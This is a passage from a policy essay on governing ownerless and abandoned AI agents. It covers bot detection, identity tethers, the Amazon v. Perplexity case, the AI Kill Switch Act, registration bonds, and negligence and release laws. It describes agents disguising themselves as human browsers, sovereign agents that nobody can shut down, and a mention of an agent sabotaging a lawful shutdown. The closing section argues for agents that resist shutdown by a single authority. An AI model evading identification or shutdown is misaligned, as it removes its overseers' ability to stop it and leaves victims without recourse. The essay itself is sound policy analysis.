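Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reports that non-human traffic is now over half the total. That figure includes search crawlers and simple scripts as well as agents. Hadfield and colleagues also cite the company's figure that requests from AI agents rose by more than 1,700 per cent, but they don't give the period or the method.

Bots' share of traffic can also differ from their share of visitors. Suppose a site has 90 human visitors who load 10 pages each, and 10 bots that load 100 pages each. The bots make up 10 per cent of the visitors but about 53 per cent of the requests. A site owner who reads that half of all traffic is automated could easily overestimate how many agents visit the site.

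Counts of bots that ignore site rules miss the bots that hide best. A site can compare its robots.txt file with its logs to count how often bots that identify themselves open forbidden pages, but a bot that presents itself as Chrome is counted as human. The count can therefore fall simply because more bots start hiding.

Firmer evidence of rule-breaking would have to come from individual disputes. In October 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms for allegedly getting round its technical controls, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). PPC Land also cites Cloudflare data showing that the number of pages Perplexity's crawlers fetched for each visitor they sent back to a site rose from 54 in January 2025 to 195 in July. The increase helps explain why sites want firmer rules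 than a text file, though it doesn't measure disobedience.

### Whether an agent without a tether stands out

The best argument for asking every agent to carry a tether is that refusal becomes visible once most lawful agents carry one, even though tethers can't stop an operator who refuses. The pizza shop in Zittrain's example has reason to suspect an unlabelled agent only if labels are normal.

Suppose a site has 1,000 visitors a day, of whom 600 are people, 380 are lawful agents and 20 are ownerless agents without tethers. Before anyone adopts tethers, the site would know only that 5 per cent of agents were ownerless, even if it could spot every agent. If 95 per cent of the lawful agents then carry a token, 39 agents lack one, and 20 of those are ownerless. The site could turn away all 39 and be right about half the time.

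This depends on the site recognizing those 39 visitors as agents. If they can pass as people, the site can't distinguish them from the 600 humans, who have no token either. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the advantage shrinks.

| How well the site spots agents without a token | Ownerless agents refused | Lawful agents refused | People refused | Ownerless share of refusals |
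|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 20 | 19 | 0 | 51% |
| Catches 80%, and wrongly flags 2% of people | 16 | 15 | 12 | 37% |
| Catches 20%, and wrongly flags 2% of people | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20% |
| Not at all, so it refuses everyone without a token | 20 | 19 | 600 | 3% |

Recent evidence on whether agents can pass as human is mixed. Amazon alleged that it could not distinguish the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser from a human customer, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon was suing Perplexity and had an interest in making the disguise sound effective. Its evidence also described employees spending many hours on tools to block Comet and detect its return, which suggests that detection was laborious but not hopeless.

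In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaint that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon evidently recognised it anyway, since people who sent Muse to shop there began seeing a popup about an unauthorised agent.

Both products come from large companies, and many people use the same software, so a retailer has plenty of traffic to study. A hobbyist's agent with its own harness produces much less, and few sites have Amazon's staff. Shambaugh, who was enforcing matplotlib's rule that contributors be human, identified MJ Rathbun as an AI agent from the description on its own website. Detection will probably get harder as models get better at using ordinary browsers, so the second row of the table seems to describe what large sites can do now better than what small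 sites will be able to do later.

### Proof of personhood

If sites can't spot the agents, they could ask people to prove they are human. A proof-of-personhood credential is a digital certificate that its holder is a real person, and each person can have only one. An issuer, such as a government or a company that scans irises, checks each applicant once and puts the credential on their phone. When a site asks, the phone sends a mathematical proof that the holder has a valid credential, without giving a name. In a well-designed scheme, each site sees a different code for the same person, so sites can't match their records but can still stop one person from opening many accounts.

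Every visitor would then arrive with an agent's token, a human credential or neither, and a site could refuse those with neither. However, a human credential shows only that a person obtained it, not that the person is present. An agent working inside its owner's browser could use a credential stored there just as it uses the owner's cookies. Asking for a fingerprint each time would prevent this but would interrupt everyone. The agent in Hu and Fangting's game bought its proofs on a grey market.

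A personhood credential also can't replace a tether, because the better it protects its holder's privacy, the less it helps a victim find whoever is responsible for an agent using it.

Credential checks burden people who have nothing to do with agents. The credential's issuer holds identity documents or body scans, and nobody can change their irises after a leak. Someone who wants to criticise an employer or a government anonymously has to trust that the issuer and the site can't combine their records. Even a mistaken suspicion that they can may keep that person quiet. If the issuer is a government, it could cancel a critic's credential and shut them out of every site that requires one.

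Some people can't get a credential, perhaps because they have no passport or smartphone, or because a scanner can't read their eyes. If 2 per cent of the 600 human visitors in the example lacked one, the site would turn away 12 people a day, as many as the imperfect detector does. But detectors wrongly block different people at different sites, whereas people without a credential would be shut out of every site that required one.

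### Amazon v. Perplexity

The fullest legal test of whether a website can keep agents out involves agents that have owners. Perplexity's Comet browser, released in July 2025, includes an optional Assistant that can shop on Amazon while logged in as the user. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. In a letter of 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents.

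Amazon sued four days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon alleged that the agent posed as a human customer. It also compared Perplexity to a burglar whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick", according to MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025).

Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and to stay within the public parts of the site. An agent that obeyed would lose access to the customer's account, which it needs to buy anything. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* recounts that Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon block its Assistant.

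On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal court in Northern California granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred Perplexity's agents from password-protected parts of Amazon and required the company to destroy the customer data they had collected. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, had established that users' consent isn't enough once a site has expressly withdrawn permission. Perplexity appealed, and the appeal court put the order on hold, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary.

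The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, threw out the injunction on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the technical facts that decided the appeal. Comet runs on the user's own computer, and only the browser exchanges data with Amazon. The Assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. The three judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, and wrote that the Assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

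The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals. The EFF, a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, welcomed this as a check on large companies that use the CFAA against newcomers. But the judges kept the ruling narrow. They declined to set general legal rules for AI agents, did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, as McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*.

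Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026), and the court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon's amended complaint, filed on 21 September, relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeal court something that its own servers contradicted. In December a judge dismissed some of the new claims but let those about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). If the assistant on any device reached Amazon from Perplexity's machines, the appeal court's reasoning would not obviously protect it.

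For now, a site in the western states can't rely on anti-hacking law to keep out an agent that runs on a customer's own computer at the customer's request. The site can still block the agent technically, as Amazon did with Muse seven weeks after losing the appeal, or enforce its terms against customers. The law firm Pearl Cohen expects contracts to become the main battleground. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, warns in a comment beneath McCarthy's post that if every site writes contractual barriers, people could incur legal liability just by visiting a site without checking its rules.

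The ruling is hard to apply to ownerless agents. The judges relied on the fact that the Assistant needed a user's direction and Perplexity's instructions, so they could always attribute the access to someone. When the travel firm's agent logs in to an airline a month after the firm closed, nobody is directing it. A court might attribute the access to whoever set up the agent, but a contract claim against the closed firm, which accepted the airline's terms, would be worth little, so the airline's practical remedy is to refuse the login.

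### What a site gains, and when to ask

A site that checked for tethers would know whom to contact when an agent caused damage, and could admit agents it would otherwise have to block. But large sites often have other reasons for keeping agents out. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, and an agent can ignore the sponsored products that bring in the money. Amazon told reporters that Muse skips its personalised pages and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords. A tether would not address the commercial objection, so a tethered Muse might well get the same popup.

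If a site uses an agent's identifier mainly to turn it away, lawful developers will leave the identifier off. Their agents will then be hard to tell apart from ownerless ones, which threatens the argument that refusal to carry a tether becomes visible. Perplexity had a paying business, a known address and millions of people on its waiting list, and it still preferred not to be recognisable. Sites would have to offer tethered agents something, such as access to customer accounts, before most developers would choose to use a tether.

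Smaller sites have less to protect and fewer staff. In the second row of the table, a site that refuses 16 ownerless agents also loses 15 lawful agents and 12 people. If each lawful visitor is worth 10 cents, the site loses $2.70 a day, and checking is worthwhile only if an ownerless agent does more than about 17 cents of harm per visit. An agent that reads a page costs the site a tiny fraction of a cent, but one that opens an account and uses it for fraud can take up a staff member's afternoon.

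Whether a site should check a visitor therefore depends on what the visitor is trying to do. Reading should stay open, since a check there would burden search engines, archives and people without credentials for almost no benefit. Hadfield and colleagues would ask more of an agent that opens a bank account, rents AI chips or synthesises biological material. On ordinary sites, the comparable actions are opening an account, publishing under it for the first time, and obtaining a key that lets software log in without a person.

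Checks at sign-up don't stop agents that already have accounts. Abandoned agents usually opened their accounts while their owners were still around, and the travel firm's airline key would have worked forever. An airline could make such keys expire unless the account holder renewed them every month on a device the agent can't operate. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, similarly recommend that sites and others keep reviewing authorisation and be able to withdraw it. An airline could introduce monthly renewal alone, without a registry, a passport check or any way of telling agents from people, because it already knows which accounts have keys. It would inconvenience businesses whose booking software has run untouched for years, and some would miss the notice.

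Deliberately released agents can look for a site that doesn't enforce tethering rules, but whether they find a suitable one depends on the task. An agent booking a hotel room can try thousands of sellers, while one trying to harass a particular programmer has to post where that programmer's colleagues will see it. MJ Rathbun could have moved its blog to any host, but GitHub was the only place it could post a link to its attack beneath the rejected proposal.

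## Laws on registration, shutdown and release

GitHub could close MJ Rathbun's account, but it could not fine the operator or order anyone else to stop serving the agent. A government can do both if it has someone to direct the order to. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed duties for companies that run large models, owners who register their agents, and anyone who abandons or releases an agent.

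### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed shutdown proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Under the text Lieu posted, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to make rules requiring certain companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from answering, end users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Companies would also have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it.

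The company would decide when to use these abilities unless the Secretary found that a serious incident had occurred. The Secretary could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to carry out the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and tell users how the order affects them. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

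The bill applies only to a company that operates a model developed with more than $100 million of computing at market prices, or a system that incorporates such a model. The company must also offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt. The artist who runs an open-weight agent on her own computer and the travel firm each fail to meet several of these conditions.

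The definition of an incident also leaves out most ownerless agents. Incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An abandoned agent that keeps rebooking flights is pursuing the goal its operator gave it, and so is a released agent whose creator told it to survive. The bill would count an agent's sabotage of a lawful shutdown as an incident, but it excludes anything that happens during structured testing. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in a test and spread to real systems, so lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion applies.

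The bill's power to suspend a "use pattern" is its most useful part for a tether, because a breach of a service's terms is grounds for suspension. If those terms required a customer to confirm every month that an unattended agent should continue, a missed confirmation would be a breach, and the provider would already have the tools to act on it. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June suggests that large providers have most of these tools now.

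The bill was still in committee in August, according to the *AI Kill Switch Act* page on PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. On its *Featured Reports* page, CNAS, the Washington think tank that published the report on sovereign agents, anticipates Democratic majorities in the new Congress but also a real prospect of stalemate with the White House.

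### Modified open models under the bill

The bill doesn't mention modified open models. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Lieu's office, says the bill would bind "developers of the most powerful AI systems", but the bill's text applies to companies that operate a model or a system containing one. A developer that publishes weights and runs no service is probably not covered, while a hosting company that earns enough from someone else's open model could be.

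Suppose someone spends $50,000 stripping the safety training from a model that cost $200 million in computing. The new version is above the $100 million threshold if the original training counts, but far below it if only the modification does. The words "a system that incorporates such technology" favour counting the original, because the modified version is built on it. But if ten hosts each earned $60 million a year from the new version, none would reach the $500 million threshold, even though together they would earn $600 million.

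The Secretary could change this without a new law, because the bill requires them to update the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, how developers make their weights available. An update could cover smaller hosts, but not copies already on other people's machines. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a similar limit on export controls, which can still work after publication only if they apply at the right chokepoints.

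### Registration as a bargain

In *Agents, Inc*, Kevin Werbach (2026) argues that tort, contract and agency law can't work on AI agents until there are ways to identify who is responsible, trace what caused a harm, establish who gave the agent its authority and ensure that money is available to settle claims. He proposes three tiers of registration, modelled on company registration, and would use legal benefits to attract owners.

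Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, like the registry design described earlier. Standard registration makes the agent a recognised legal object with defined attributes and gives its owner legal protections. Werbach treats limited liability, which caps what an owner can lose, as the main incentive to register. A court could set the cap aside if an owner abuses it, as courts sometimes do with sham companies. Full registration also requires a surety bond (a sum set aside for claims) and a contract, readable by both people and software, that sets out how to settle disputes. Werbach expects insurers to use the records to price cover for agents, so the system could sustain itself without government mandates.

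The bond would help most after an owner has gone. If the travel firm had posted $20,000, and a month after it closed its agent wrongly cancelled 100 passengers' seats at a cost of $150 each, the bond would cover the whole $15,000. Without it, the passengers would have to claim against a company with nothing left. Bonds usually carry a yearly premium, so if the registry dropped any agent whose bond had lapsed, the bond would also work as a slow tether. The tether would fail if the owner had paid several years' premiums in advance.

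Limited liability could also encourage neglect. An owner who can lose no more than the bond has less reason to check on an agent once it stops being useful. Company registries partly deal with this by requiring companies to file regular returns and striking off those that stop. An agent registry could do the same, but striking off an agent would have no effect unless hosts and services then refused it.

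The limited liability in Werbach's bargain appeals to people who expect to be held responsible. Someone who intends to release an ownerless agent gains nothing from it if no one can find them to sue.

Under other schemes, agents should have a traceable owner, but nobody has to register them. The companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing agents, including "Traceable Identity", "Interruptibility" and "Human Oversight". Such principles are voluntary and carry no penalties of their own. The EU's AI Act will require providers of certain high-risk systems to enter them in a public database, but each entry describes a product, so the database would not change if customers abandoned their running copies.

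In IDM's *AI kill switch no silver bullet*, Daniel Popovski of the Governance Institute of Australia calls a kill switch a last resort. He says organisations that deploy agents should make named individuals accountable for deploying and overseeing them, and should not pass that responsibility to the developer. Boards would approve a statement of what each agent may decide and when a person must step in. This suits a company whose employee has left, because the company can name a successor, but it doesn't help when the company itself has closed.

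### Negligence and the forgotten agent

Even without a new statute, someone harmed by an abandoned agent can sue for negligence. In most common-law countries, the victim has to show that the owner owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

A well-known American test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The court held the barge's owner partly responsible because nobody was aboard during working hours.

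The same test applies to a forgotten agent. Suppose a company would need an hour of staff time, worth $50, to find and retire an old agent that can still make payments. If the agent has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the expected loss is $200, and leaving it running is careless. If the agent can only read a public weather page, the expected loss might be a few cents, and the company can reasonably leave it running.

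A tether that is easy to set would make negligence easier to prove. If an owner could set an expiry date in ten seconds, the burden of taking that precaution would be close to zero, and failing to take it would look careless for almost any agent that can spend money or publish. The owner could not rely on the excuse that nobody else sets one. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tug owners supplied them.

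Victims still face several obstacles to recovering their losses. American courts often reject negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, which is the harm a stray agent is most likely to cause. If an outsider takes over the agent, the owner may argue that the outsider's crime caused the harm. If the owner has died, the victim has to claim against the estate, which may have paid out its assets long before the agent did any damage.

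The threat of a lawsuit also has to influence owners when they set an agent up, because they can't respond to it once they have forgotten the agent. A statute could help by making the last registered owner liable until someone takes the agent over or shuts it down, as some places do with abandoned cars. But a harsh penalty might give owners who discover damage late a reason to stay silent. Capping liability for owners who set an expiry and report problems promptly would reduce that risk.

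### When nobody knows who released the agent

The victim of a deliberate release would have little trouble showing carelessness, since the releaser chose to give up the means of stopping the agent, but would find it harder to identify the releaser.

| What the victim needs | Forgotten agent with a billing record | Signed art project | Release under a false name |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defendant | The account holder | The artist | Nobody known |
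| Proof of carelessness | Failure to retire the agent | Giving up the means to stop it | The same, with no one to accuse |
| Proof of cause | The provider's and host's logs | Logs, if the agent's hosts kept them | Logs that lead to an anonymous account |
| Money to pay | The owner or employer | The artist, if she has any | Perhaps the agent's wallet |

In the United States, a victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make companies hand over account records. This works if the trail ends at a bank or cloud company that checked its customer's identity, but the case can't go further if the trail ends at a wallet or a computing market that doesn't require a name.

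A victim who narrows the suspects to a small group may still lose a civil claim, which normally requires showing that a defendant is more than 50 per cent likely to be responsible. If five people each released the same agent from the same code, and the victim can't tell whose copy caused the harm, each is only 20 per cent likely to be responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), California's highest court dealt with a similar problem by requiring two careless hunters each to prove that his shot had not hit the plaintiff. A court might require similar proof from the five releasers, but only if the victim could identify them and bring them to court.

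Criminal law adds the problem of intent. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, that agents now strain this assumption, and that Congress may need to act. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that lawmakers and legal experts are debating whether to use the anti-hacking statute, Federal Trade Commission rules or new legislation, and that existing law may give no clear answer. That debate concerns AI companies with known addresses. An owner who forgot an agent is even less likely to have intended a break-in.

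### Making release itself an offence

Under a law against release, the offence would be complete when someone knowingly started an agent that no person could stop. Prosecutors would not have to show that the releaser wanted a particular crime or that a particular copy of the agent committed it. Ball writes in Hyperdimensional that such releases may one day be crimes, "or at least grave sins".

The Morris worm of 1988 offers a partial precedent. Morris said he never meant to damage anything, but in 1991 an appeals court upheld his conviction, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that he intended to access computers without permission. He launched the worm from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from him at Cornell, but people identified him within days, partly because a friend gave a reporter his initials.

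An offence of abandoning an agent would be hard to draft. People routinely leave agents running unattended, for example overnight, so the offence would have to depend on giving up the means to stop the agent. That definition would also cover an owner who sealed a trading agent's keys to protect them from thieves but intended to stay in charge. Lawmakers could exempt such owners if a second person could stop the agent, or if the agent lost its funding when no one had recently confirmed that it should keep running.

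Such a law would most affect people who want credit for what they do. An artist who stages a release as a performance has to be known for it, and some of the people Ball met have considerable resources to lose. A believer who thinks a prosecution would help the cause may go ahead anyway. A fraudster is already hiding from the police, so one more offence changes little.

### What CNAS recommends

Ben Hayum's November report for CNAS makes eight recommendations, six of which Novosti describes. Hayum wants AI companies and government agencies to test whether sovereign agents could emerge, and to build secure environments for studying them. He proposes a joint government and industry group, and new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems. He also wants the United States to lead international efforts to limit the release of open-weight models, and to establish the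 liability of developers and deployers for the harm sovereign agents do.

Liability applies to a releaser who can be found, while stronger identity and payment checks apply to companies whose services an agent needs, whether or not anyone knows who released it. Digi24 quotes the advice in Hayum's report that the United States prepare for preventive measures to fail and limit what sovereign agents could then do.

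Limits on open weights would come too late for models already in circulation, but they would affect what agents could do in future. At the start of December, the best open model was about three months behind closed ones on the scores that Raschka tracks. If all new open releases stopped then while closed models kept improving, the gap a year later would be about 15 months. The gap would matter most for agents that have to compete for paid work, while an agent that posts insults could keep using an old model for years.

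Limits on releasing open-weight models depend heavily on other countries joining in, because several of the leading open models are Chinese. CNAS says that Beijing announced draft export controls late in 2026 that may mark a shift away from its long support for open-weight models. That makes an international limit more plausible than it seemed a year earlier, though China's reasons may have little to do with ownerless agents. One country that keeps publishing open models could also undo the agreement.

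Opponents think limits on open models would do too much harm. The Cato Institute, in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, argues that government restrictions would do more harm to innovation and liberty than open models do to security. Open models can be cheaper and easier to adapt, and they make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August says that America's lead in AI will depend on a strong, open ecosystem and on giving people more control over the technology they use. Most people who rely on open models have no interest in releasing an ownerless agent, so a limit would burden many users to restrain a few.

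### Ball's argument against a ban

Ball rejects limits on open models for another reason. He thinks self-sovereign agents will arrive whatever governments do, and that people may need more open models to defend themselves.

He also expects a ban on the agents themselves to backfire. If no lawful business may deal with them, agents that would have earned money legally must turn to crime or run out of money. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which in his view made the drug trade worse. He would instead give every agent a lasting identifier, as an American child gets a Social Security number. An agent with a human user would be linked to that person, while one without would be marked as self-sovereign and could still trade. If it committed crimes, businesses would refuse to deal with it and the authorities would freeze its assets.

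Ball would by default bar even admitted self-sovereign agents from buying property or operating heavy machinery. He wants people to be able to speak anonymously online, but not to rent large-scale computing or order synthetic DNA without giving a name. He also floats a form of collective punishment, in which every self-sovereign agent using a model would be barred if enough agents running that model committed crimes. This would give AI systems doing research at AI companies an incentive to make their successors behave. But a rival could run criminal agents on a model to get it barred, and it would be hard to tell whether a heavily modified open model still belonged to the same family as the original.

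Whether a ban increases crime depends on how many agents turn to crime and how many stop operating, and nobody has measured either number. For example, 10 out of 100 self-funding agents might commit crimes even if businesses admitted them. If 30 committed crimes under a ban and the other 70 ran out of money, the number committing crimes would triple. If many were bad at crime and only 5 turned to it, the number would halve.

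The drug comparison probably overstates the danger, because people who want a banned drug usually can't buy a legal version, while customers of a banned agent can get the same blog post or translation from an agent that has an owner. The banned agent therefore loses its market. It might still turn to fraud, and Ball's argument still applies there because fraud victims don't choose a supplier.

One commenter on the essay rejected the claim of inevitability, calling it outrageous that people at the companies building dangerous systems say only others can make them stop. Another noted that an identity system establishes who is accountable for a decision but not whether the decision was right.

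Ball's scheme also leaves victims with little compensation. Freezing the blogging agent's wallet might recover a few weeks of its $32 surplus. Werbach's bond could help if self-sovereign agents had to post one before trading. Victims could then claim from the bond even though the agent had no owner, but still no one could stop the agent.

A government could punish people for releasing agents and still admit the agents already running. But admitting them makes release more profitable, especially for a developer who takes a share of an agent's earnings. Treating anyone who receives such a share as the agent's owner would remove much of that incentive, but it would also make the developer liable for an agent they may be unable to stop.

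### The case for agents nobody can shut down

Some people see the lack of an off switch as a protection. Qu and colleagues note that a self-sovereign agent could keep running after its operator disappears. That could be the main attraction of using one to republish banned news in a country that imprisons journalists. If the agent has a registered owner and an off switch, the police can arrest the owner and force them to shut it down. Democratic governments can also order a shutdown, as the United States did with two of Anthropic's models in June.

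The argument is strongest against giving one government or company the power to stop an agent, and much weaker against letting any human have that power. The news agent could have five trustees in five countries, each with a signing key, and keep running as long as at least one of them confirmed each month. Censors would have to silence all five to stop it. If all five lost interest, the agent would stop within a month.

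If any one of five trustees can keep the agent alive, they may disagree about when it should end, so they would also need a way to stop it early, perhaps by a vote of three. A government could then force that vote by arresting three of them. Requiring all five to agree would protect the agent better against arrests, but a harmful agent could keep running if one trustee refused or could no longer be reached.
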